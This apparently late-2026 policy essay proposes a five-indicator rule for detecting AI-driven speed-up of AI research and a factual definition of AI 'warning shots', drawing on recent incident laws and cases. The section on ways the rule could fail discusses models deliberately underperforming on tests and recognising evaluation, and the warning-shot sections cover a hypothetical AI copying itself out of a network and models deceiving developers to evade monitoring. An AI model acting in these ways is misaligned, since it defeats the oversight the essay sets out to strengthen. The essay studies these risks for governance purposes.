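For an AI threshold, diffusion would mean spread across research tasks and across developers. Spread across tasks matters because the slowest part of a job can limit the speed of the whole. In a discussion of a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one commenter pointed out that if coding takes half of a team's time and AI can't speed up the other half, even instant coding can only double the team's output.

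A speedup across several developers is a poor requirement. There are only a few leading developers, and they use similar methods, so three of them speeding up together is weaker evidence than a fall in output across dozens of industries. One company could also create the danger by itself. The rule therefore requires a speedup across tasks within a company, and only records how many other companies have met that requirement.

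Duration becomes persistence over several model releases, which is the weakest of the three translations. The committee waits partly because economic activity may recover, and a brief dip would then not count as a recession. But capabilities rarely reverse. Once a company has a model that can do a researcher's job, it can keep running that model, so waiting another six months only guards against errors in the tests. The pace of progress can fall back, as it would after a one-time jump, so it makes sense to require persistence for pace but not for ability.

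For the same reason, the rule has no equivalent of a trough. To end its precautions, a company would normally have to show that it could now control the danger, because it could rarely show that the ability had disappeared.

### Five indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of the extent and effects of automation in AI research. It argues that no single measure is reliable but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

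Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research is a capability threshold that can be crossed in either of two ways. One is that a model can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company, or their equivalent, for a similar total cost. The other is that AI capabilities improve dramatically faster, whatever the mechanism. He pairs each tripwire with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use within about a year. For biological weapons, for example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

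A hardest-case test like this is slow and expensive, but evaluators can build cheaper rule-out tests from the steps a model would have to complete to pass it. A model that passes the hardest test may still lack the dangerous ability, but there is no longer a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks a company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

The task list for the rule comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic's measurement similarly distinguishes AI that "collaborates" from AI that "leads", according to Wheatley's *Anthropic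 details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

| Indicator | Source of the idea | Cut-off | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on a broad index, over the three latest frontier models | Karnofsky | 1.5 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Anyone, for public models; outsiders with access, for the rest |
| Month-long research projects on which AI alone matches a human team at similar cost | Chan and colleagues; Karnofsky | 5 out of 10 | An outside group that runs or observes the trial |
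| Research tasks that AI leads (level 4 or 5) | Anthropic; Epoch AI | 30 out of 60 | Evaluators inside the company who can read records of AI use |
| Researchers' time spent directing AI and reviewing its work | Chan and colleagues | 50 percent | An auditor with access to time-tracking data |
| Share of research computing power used to run AI agents | Anthropic; Chan and colleagues | 25 percent | An auditor with access to computing records |

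The first two indicators come from tests, and the other three come from records of a company's work. All of them can mislead.

The pace can rise because of a new training method or a larger budget. The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, would pass the cut-off, but its estimate that includes all developers' models, 1.4, would not.

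The research trial's result depends on which projects the organizers choose, since well-defined projects favor AI working alone. Chan and colleagues also warn that participants' skill varies between trials, so a better result for AI this year may only mean that it competed against less skilled people.

Ratings of which tasks AI leads are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Simply counting those tasks also gives writing a summary the same weight as deciding what to study. Future AI systems may also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For example, they might never need to write a memo because they could share their findings in some other way.

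An indicator of how much time researchers spend reviewing AI's work could rise because AI is doing most of the research, or because its work is full of mistakes.

Computing power is easier to check, and Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But the share of it used by AI agents can rise because the agents waste it, or fall because they need less of it to run. Somebody also has to sort the company's computing jobs into categories.

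Several popular measures are missing from the table. A staff survey is easy to run, but METR concluded that the one behind Anthropic's February decision provided little evidence, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The share of code that AI writes reached a high level too early to be useful. According to The Decoder, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that entered Anthropic's production codebase by the second quarter of 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

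The number of human researchers could be a misleading indicator. Full automation should eventually reduce it, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive and they still do the work that AI can't. A company might therefore hire faster until just before it stopped needing researchers.

The rule also leaves out Anthropic's measure of how well people oversee AI agents, because that measure shows how prepared a company is for a speed-up. Preparedness matters for choosing safeguards but is not evidence that the speed-up has happened.

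### Two levels and a borderline category

A company updates the five figures every quarter, and the rule gives one of these results:

- *Early alert.* Any two indicators are past their cut-offs. The company takes precautions that are cheap compared with the possible harm, such as recording everything its AI agents do and tightening access to model weights.
- *Confirmation.* At least three indicators are past their cut-offs, including one based on tests and one based on work records. The company takes the expensive measures it has promised.
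- *Confirmation by the hardest case.* AI alone matches the human teams on all ten research projects. This is enough without any other indicator.
- *Borderline case.* If the count falls below two and stays there for two quarters, the alert ends and the episode goes on the public record as borderline.

The research trial can count as one indicator among several or, if its result is strong enough, be sufficient alone. Restructuring costs have the same two uses in Laeven and Valencia's definition, where they are one of six measures but are sufficient alone if high enough. But full replacement of researchers should not be the *only* route to confirmation. METR criticized Anthropic's February argument partly because it did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

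Making the borderline category automatic removes some discretion. Whoever compiles a crisis list can leave out a near miss, as Laeven and Valencia did with Switzerland in 2023, but under this rule every alert becomes either a confirmation or a borderline case.

Here are eight quarters of invented data for one company, with figures past the cut-off in bold. The company runs the research trial every other quarter and carries each result forward to the next quarter.

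| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace (cut-off 1.5) | 1.0 | 1.2 | **1.6** | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | **1.6** | **1.8** |
| Projects matched (5 of 10) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tasks led by AI (30 of 60) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 28 | **31** |
| Time with AI (50 percent) | 20 | 24 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 41 | 45 | 48 |
| Computing for agents (25 percent) | 12 | 16 | **26** | 19 | 21 | 24 | **27** | **33** |
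| Number past cut-off | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Result | None | None | Alert | Alert continues | Borderline | None | Alert | Confirmed |

Suppose a new training method caused the jump in pace in quarter 3, and the company ran an unusual number of agents that quarter to test the resulting model. Both effects fade, and the company ends its precautions after quarter 5. Someone who looked only at pace would have wrongly declared a crossing in quarter 3.

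The rise in quarters 7 and 8 is broader. AI now leads 31 of the 60 tasks, and a third of the research computing power goes to running agents. The rule confirms a crossing in quarter 8, although AI matches human teams on only four projects and researchers spend slightly less than half of their time with AI. A rule that required all five indicators would not yet show a crossing.

### Why five indicators may be worth only one

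Suppose each indicator has a 10 percent chance of passing its cut-off in a quarter when AI is not substantially speeding up research. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five pass is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 percent. The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to choose three or four indicators out of five. If each indicator also has a 70 percent chance of detecting a real speed-up, the same calculation with 0.7 and 0.3 gives about 84 percent. Combining the indicators therefore seems to reduce false alarms to less than a tenth while catching *more* of the real cases.

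This depends almost entirely on independence. If all five indicators always move together, they are really one indicator, and the rule has the same 10 percent false-signal rate and 70 percent detection rate as any one of them. It does not even take all five:

| Indicators that always move together | False signals | Real cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 84% |
| Two | 2.8% | 78% |
| Three | 10% | 70% |
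| All five | 10% | 70% |

If three of the indicators in a three-of-five rule move together, they can satisfy the rule on their own, and the other two are too few to satisfy it without them. Adding two more benchmarks to the index of model capabilities would therefore lengthen the list of indicators but might not improve the rule.

Indicators should rise together when AI speeds up research, but benchmark-based indicators can also rise together for many other reasons. The same models take all the tests, and most of the tests cover programming and mathematics, the subjects on which developers concentrate. If test questions leak into the training data, they can raise several scores at once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, six months after the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up. The two results support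 each other as evidence that models improved faster, but they are not two separate pieces of evidence that AI was doing the research.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given level of performance. Evaluators would calculate this from benchmark scores, so it has the same weaknesses as those scores, even though it seems like a different kind of measure.

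Only two of the rule's five indicators depend on tests, but the other three also share a weakness. All three would rise if managers told every researcher to use AI agents for everything, even if the research went no faster. Confirmation therefore requires at least one indicator of each kind. Suppose the two test indicators always move together, the three work indicators always move together, and the two groups are independent, each giving a false signal 10 percent of the time. Requiring both kinds then cuts the rule's false-signal rate from 10 percent to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), because both groups have to be wrong at once.

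Requiring both groups to signal at once also means that the rule would confirm only 49 percent of real cases in a given quarter (0.7 × 0.7). Either group alone can trigger an alert before confirmation, and at least one would do so in 91 percent of real cases. Without these alerts, the low confirmation rate would be unacceptable. But letting either group trigger an alert also creates a 19 percent chance of a false one each quarter, or about one every five quarters. If all five indicators were independent, a false alert would occur about once every three years.

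The 10 and 70 percent figures are assumptions. Nobody has a list of occasions when AI did or did not speed up AI research, comparable to Michaillat's list of recessions. For now, a designer can therefore calculate how the rule would behave but not how accurate it is.

### How likely must a crossing be before a company acts?

The right point depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the company has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss. If the company acts, its expected loss from being wrong is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does not act, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

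*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability reaches 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should wait until the probability reaches 50 percent.

This is the reason for having two levels. Precautions that impose little burden should begin on weak evidence, while measures that do nearly as much harm as they prevent need strong evidence. Karnofsky similarly writes that the less burdensome it is to reduce a risk, the less anyone needs to establish that the risk is likely. He thinks developers should take the least burdensome measures as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, without any if-then commitment.

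To use the action point, the company has to turn a count of indicators into a probability. That requires a starting estimate of how likely a crossing was before the quarter's figures came in. With independent indicators and the same 10 and 70 percent rates, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Indicators past their cut-offs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crossing, starting from 10 percent | 1% | 17% | 81% | 99% |
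| Probability of a crossing, starting from 5 percent | 0.5% | 9% | 67% | 98% |

For two indicators and a starting estimate of 10 percent, for example, the calculation is

(0.1 × 0.7² × 0.3³) / (0.1 × 0.7² × 0.3³ + 0.9 × 0.1² × 0.9³) ≈ 0.17

A rule that issues an alert at two indicators and a confirmation at three fits action points of 10 and 50 percent fairly well, but the fit is not very robust. Someone who starts from a probability of 5 percent would reach only 9 percent after two signals and would not yet act. Dependence between the indicators matters even more. If both signals come from test indicators that always move together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability of a crossing is about 3 percent instead of 17 percent.

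The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage. Suppose that three months of precautions cost $100 million, and that skipping them after a real crossing adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $900 million, nine times the cost of the precautions, so the company should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 10 percent. If the added risk is only 0.09 percentage points, as another expert might think, the expected harm falls to $90 million and the action point rises to about 53 percent. People who agree on how to read the indicators can therefore still disagree about whether to act, and better measurement won't resolve that.

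The formula also assumes that the precautions work. If they prevent only half of the harm, a miss is 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9 times, and the action point rises from 10 to 18 percent.

### Ways the rule could fail

A company could avoid the expensive measures by falsifying only a few ratings. In quarter 8 of the invented data, AI leads 31 tasks. Moving two of them from level 4 ("leads") to level 3 ("collaborates") would leave 29 and lower the result from a confirmation to an alert. An honest evaluator might make the same change. Chan and colleagues expect that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations, and that companies may leave out weak test results. A company could also exaggerate its figures to impress investors.

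The best protection is for the company to fix the task list, the rating guide and the categories of computing before it collects any data, and for outsiders to re-rate a random sample. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would make such checks possible. The company should also publish the figures along with the result, so that everyone can see that a decision depended on two tasks. Even with these safeguards, interested parties may influence the choice of indicators. Two of this rule's indicators draw on Anthropic's proposal, and two draw on Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

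Models may also underperform on purpose. Discussing tests for misaligned behavior, Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. A model that held back in the research trial would lower one indicator, and could prevent confirmation by the hardest case and lower the measured pace of progress. The three work indicators are harder to affect this way, because a model doing much of a company's research shows up in the company's computing records and its researchers' schedules. A large gap between weak test results and heavy use at work should prompt an investigation, even if the count of indicators is low.

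Evaluators can also measure how well they detect deliberate underperformance. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a company instructs a model to sabotage research and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. The company could do the same with a model instructed to underperform. A gap remains if a model holds back both in tests and at work. The rule would be correct in the narrow sense that the model would not be speeding up research at that moment, but the company would not know what the model could do if it stopped holding back.

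Saturated tests are a more ordinary problem. Anthropic reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 percent of the time on CORE-Bench, and that they had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A rule based on that benchmark would have become useless within a few releases. Until evaluators replace a saturated test, the rule needs a default. The safest is to count the test as past its cut-off, which follows Karnofsky's advice about models that pass the hardest available test. This will cause some false alarms, and it gives developers a reason to pay for harder tests.

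The rule could also include a measure that doesn't depend on test questions, such as pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss figures in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much better at research without changing its loss. Loss could probably add useful evidence to the rule, but it would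 be a poor replacement for tests of research ability.

Finally, some figures may be missing. If the company withholds one indicator and the rule still requires three, the chance of detecting a real speed-up falls from 84 to 65 percent, assuming the indicators are independent. The company can therefore make a confirmation less likely by withholding data. Counting a withheld figure as past its cut-off removes that incentive, because two of the other four are then enough. Detection rises to 92 percent, but false signals rise from 0.9 to 5 percent. This approach seems too harsh for a figure that is merely late. For a slow research trial, it is more reasonable to carry the last result forward for a quarter or two.

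A company may have good reasons to keep a figure from the public, such as protecting its research from competitors, but it could show the figure to an outside evaluator, who would report only whether it was past the cut-off. METR did something similar in its investigation of Anthropic, where it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A yes-or-no report would hide that kind of uncertainty, so the evaluator should also report how close the figure was to the cut-off and whether another reasonable analysis would have changed the answer.

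## How can an AI warning shot be defined before it happens?

The five-indicator rule is for judging an ability, but a company or government can also promise to act after an event. Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to eventually persuade governments to regulate AI more strictly, but they mean different things by the term. Unless people agree on a definition beforehand, they will argue about it during an emergency, when many of them have a stake in the answer.

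### Definitions that depend on the reaction

EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference page on an effective altruism website, has the strictest definition. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces the risk of human extinction, or of something comparably bad, by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises this concern, such as an AI system failure or even a persuasive book, but notes that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

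Other writers use "warning shot" for a near miss, on the grounds that an event that does real damage is a disaster and not a warning. Another proposal counts an event as a convincing warning shot only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterward. Here is how the four definitions would treat some invented events:

| Event | Catastrophe that raises concern | Any event that raises concern | Near miss | Most policymakers want to stop |
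|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted pandemic kills a million people, and fear of AI rises | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The same pandemic, but nobody discovers AI's part in it | No | No | No | No |
| Engineers catch an AI system copying itself out of a company's network, and fear of AI rises | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| The same escape attempt, but the public shrugs | No | No | Yes | No |
| A book persuades many people that AI is dangerous | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |

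Three of the four definitions exclude any event that people ignore, however dangerous it was. The near-miss definition doesn't depend on whether people react, but it excludes every actual disaster.

Defining a warning shot by the reaction also makes it useless as a trigger. Suppose a government promises to halt the training of stronger models after a warning shot, and defines a warning shot as an event that makes most policymakers want to stop AI development. The promise takes effect only when most policymakers already want to stop, so it adds nothing. Anyone who opposes the halt can prevent it by persuading people not to worry.

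How people react to an event also depends on what they already believed. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, skeptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.10 percent. They expected to raise that estimate only to 0.25 percent after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage.

Even a strong reaction may not be the one safety advocates want. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) compares six related terms, including "Sputnik moment", which is when a country realizes its rivals have a technology it lacks. Such a moment would probably speed up AI development.

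A definition based on the reaction can still suit historians, who want to know which events changed policy. But a trigger has to depend on facts that investigators can check before anyone knows how the public will respond.

### Legal definitions that already work as triggers

Laws in California, New York and the European Union already define some AI events by factual criteria. These laws mostly require a company to report such an event, not to change how it develops AI.

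California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have contributed materially by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
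- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

Deception is the only one of these incidents that a company must report before anyone has been hurt. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the law for requiring death or injury in the other cases. A developer can usually see that someone has stolen its weights, but it may never learn what the thief did with them. The paper quotes wording from the law's whistleblower protections, which also cover thefts that lead to property damage, but the reporting duty covers only thefts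 that lead to death or injury.

CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would take effect on January 1, 2026. Developers and members of the public can now file reports through a confidential portal at the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office does not have to publish anonymized summaries until 2027.

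New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The main difference is the deadline. A developer in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't postpone its report by putting off the determination. Company policies on capability thresholds generally lack such a rule, but one would be easy to add.

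The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". It covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no numerical cut-offs, so a single death qualifies.

Two groups of companies have to report serious incidents. The first is providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among their duties, which lawmakers have since postponed. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a June vote of 423 to 57 to start these duties on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Council of the EU gave final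 approval on June 29, with a start date of August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Lawmakers did not postpone the duties of the other group, the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office gained full power on August 2, 2026 to enforce those duties, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will also receive some incident reports directly. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for these models report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

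| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm cut-off | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | One death or serious harm to health, among others |
| Counts without confirmed harm | Deception of the developer | Same | Some violations of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
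| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the summary of the Code |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force for the most powerful models; delayed for high-risk systems |

The state laws may not last. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

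None of these definitions fits a warning shot very well. California's main cut-off is so high that an event meeting it is already the kind of disaster a warning should help prevent. The EU's definition would include many accidents that reveal no larger danger. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers also have no agreed way to measure "serious harm" to health. They prefer the approach of the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which set moderate cut-offs on several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

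### A definition borrowed from banking crises

Economists who list banking crises look for evidence of distress, and some also grade its severity or record borderline cases. The definition below applies these practices to AI. Both the definition and its cut-offs are invented, and no company or government uses them.

An event counts as an AI warning shot if it meets three conditions:

- *Harm or near harm.* The event did harm of at least grade 2 on the scale below, or would have done so if a particular safeguard, person or piece of luck had not stopped it. Investigators must be able to name what stopped it.
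- *A larger danger.* The same ability or failure could plausibly lead to harm of grade 4 or 5.
- *AI as a material cause.* Without AI, the harm would probably not have happened, or would have been much smaller or slower.

| Grade | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Minor harm that people can easily reverse |
| 2 | Theft of sensitive data or large financial losses, without deaths |
| 3 | A death, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
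| 4 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| 5 | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

Grade 3 roughly follows the EU's definition, grade 4 California's, and grade 5 the level of harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. Each event gets two grades, one for the harm it did and one for the harm it could plausibly have led to.

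A few events would automatically count as warning shots, much as Laeven and Valencia need only severe bank losses to identify a banking crisis. Gomez and colleagues propose three: a model gives someone help with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. By the time anyone confirms harm from such an event, it may be too late to limit the damage.

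The response to an event is recorded separately and does not affect whether the event counts as a warning shot. Laeven and Valencia normally require a government response before they count a banking crisis, but a weak response to an AI event may only mean that officials didn't understand what had happened. The record of responses would include OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, as well as any decision to do nothing.

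An event is a borderline case if it clearly meets two conditions but the evidence on the third is disputed, missing or close to the cutoff. The entry names the condition in doubt, so readers know what new evidence would change the result.

### Three events from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic discovered that a hacking group linked to the Chinese state was using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic disrupted the campaign and reported that Claude had carried out most of the operation on its own.

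Espionage is grade 2 harm, but hackers who can spy on critical infrastructure might also be able to disable it, which could reach grade 4. It is less obvious that AI was a material cause, because state hackers ran successful spying campaigns long before AI could help them and might have run this one anyway. But if AI did most of the work, the campaign would probably have been much smaller or slower without it, which is enough to make AI a material cause under the definition.

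The main weakness is that the evidence comes from the company that makes the tool. Anthropic has records that nobody else can see. It also has mixed incentives, because the report was embarrassing but advertised its model's capabilities.

Gomez and colleagues also tested their own criteria on this campaign, which qualified for immediate international escalation. California's law probably would not have required a report, even if it had already been in force, because nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and human hackers directed the campaign.

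The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is much harder to classify. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Minab strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

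Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The harm is grade 4, so only the cause is in doubt. Palantir's denial and the press accounts could both be true, since software can work as designed while people trust it too much. The definition requires that AI made a difference, even if it did not malfunction. AI may have made little difference if the school was on an old target list that planners would have used anyway, but it may have been a material cause if it produced targets faster than people could check them. Targeting records could help settle the question, but outsiders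 do not have them. For now, the strike is a borderline case with disputed attribution.

The legal definitions mostly exclude such events. California's definition of a catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Gomez and colleagues follow the existing exclusions, so they discarded a similar case, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. Even if a regulator has no authority over an army, that does not justify leaving some of the deadliest events off a public list.

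The third event did very little harm. In early 2026, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use to log in to online services, in less than three minutes. Gomez and colleagues judged that criminals could have done severe damage with these, and treated the event as a near miss that deserved an alert. This is also a borderline case, because any website can leave a database exposed, and AI agents made the mistake more dangerous without obviously causing it.

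| Event | Harm done | Possible harm | AI as a material cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | 2 | 4 | Probable | Warning shot |
| Minab school strike | 4 | 4 or more | Disputed | Borderline |
| Moltbook database | 1 | 4 | Doubtful | Borderline |

Another person could reasonably give different grades, especially for possible harm, which requires guessing what might have happened.

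### Was AI the cause?

Gomez and colleagues also first ask whether AI was a cause, and they rate their confidence in the answer. They immediately exclude any event that fails this test. For example, they excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

This makes sense for deciding whether to call an international meeting that week. For a lasting record, it is better to keep such a case on the borderline list, since evidence about AI's role may arrive months later. Laeven and Valencia could reclassify Portugal and Slovenia partly because both were already on their list.

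Investigators may never find evidence of AI's role in a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, the virus might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with a model, but an attacker could spread these over several accounts, or run an open model that leaves no records with any company. A company that keeps only the conversations it flags as suspicious might have deleted the important ones, because a safeguard that failed to block them may also have failed to flag them.

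The usual test of cause can also fail when AI makes a familiar harm more common. Suppose criminals break into 100 hospitals a year, and the number rises to 150 after they start using AI, with nothing else changing. AI is responsible for 50 of the attacks, or a third. But each attack, considered alone, would probably have happened without AI, so an investigator who went through them one by one might blame AI for none of them.

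The solution is to assess the attacks together. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a root cause, as the EU's rules for financial firms already require. They grouped the nonconsensual sexualized images of real people that users made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Together the images counted as severe, though a single one might not have.

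Even then, the result depended on judgment. On a stricter reading of the scale, the images did not reach "severe" in any single category of harm, and the framework has no rule for adding up harm across categories. The test covered only ten incidents, which the researchers chose themselves.

### Harms without a date

Some harms don't occur as a distinct event. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their problems. If ChatGPT did contribute, no one could date when the harm began, and a trigger based on whether the harm is present would be on either all the time or never.

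Gomez and colleagues suggest a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and raises an alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company could similarly report when the share of users at risk stayed above a hypothetical 0.10 percent for three months in a row. This would give a slow harm a date, but the date has the same weakness as a breakpoint in test scores, because the figure could rise when the company gets better at detecting distress. Companies also currently define such problems differently.

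### What past warnings led to

AI Impacts collected events that activists had used to argue for stricter control of a technology. For each one, it graded the harm and its relevance to the activists' concerns, and noted the policies that followed.

| Event | Harm | Relevance | Policy that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Reinforced a trend toward stricter US safety rules |
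| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant in one region | High | A treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Catastrophic locally | High | Two treaties on nuclear accidents |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Significant in one region | Low | Helped lead to an EU moratorium on genetically modified crops |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Low | Same as for mad cow disease |
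| Theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, 2019 | Significant worldwide | Unclear | No significant change |

Neither an event's harm nor its relevance predicts the response very well. A cloned sheep and a cattle disease had little to do with the safety of genetically modified crops, but both contributed to restrictions on them. This is further evidence against defining warning shots by the reaction, but it is rough. AI Impacts had not studied all of its cases closely, and it chose well-known ones, so events that everyone ignored were less likely to be included.

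Clear attribution seems to help a warning shot prompt a response. Scientists could trace the radioactive fallout from Chernobyl across Europe to a single reactor, whereas governments argued about the origin of COVID-19 and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join.

It also helps to have a policy ready. Before the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and members on both sides of the Cold War, and countries adopted the two treaties within five months of the accident. Chemists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974, 11 years before scientists discovered the hole. By the time countries agreed on a treaty, the UN's environment program had prepared the negotiations and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes, so a ban no longer conflicted with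 DuPont's interests.

But a capable institution is not enough. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was available, yet countries agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Much less radiation crossed borders than after Chernobyl, and the main treaties already existed.

AI has no equivalent of the atomic agency, and its leading developers are in the United States and China, which compete over the technology. These cases suggest that an AI disaster could lead to quick action within one country, as Three Mile Island did, but that an international agreement would take longer.

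### Getting used to it

Societies may also adapt to AI incidents without doing much about the cause. If cyberattacks get slightly worse every few months, people will probably compare each one with the last, and no single attack will seem like a turning point.

A near miss can even make people less worried. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that one person may conclude from a near miss that the danger is serious, while another may conclude that it is exaggerated because nothing bad happened. Some people think the nuclear near misses of the Cold War show that the danger was exaggerated. Early misbehavior by AI is especially easy to dismiss because it tends to look clumsy.

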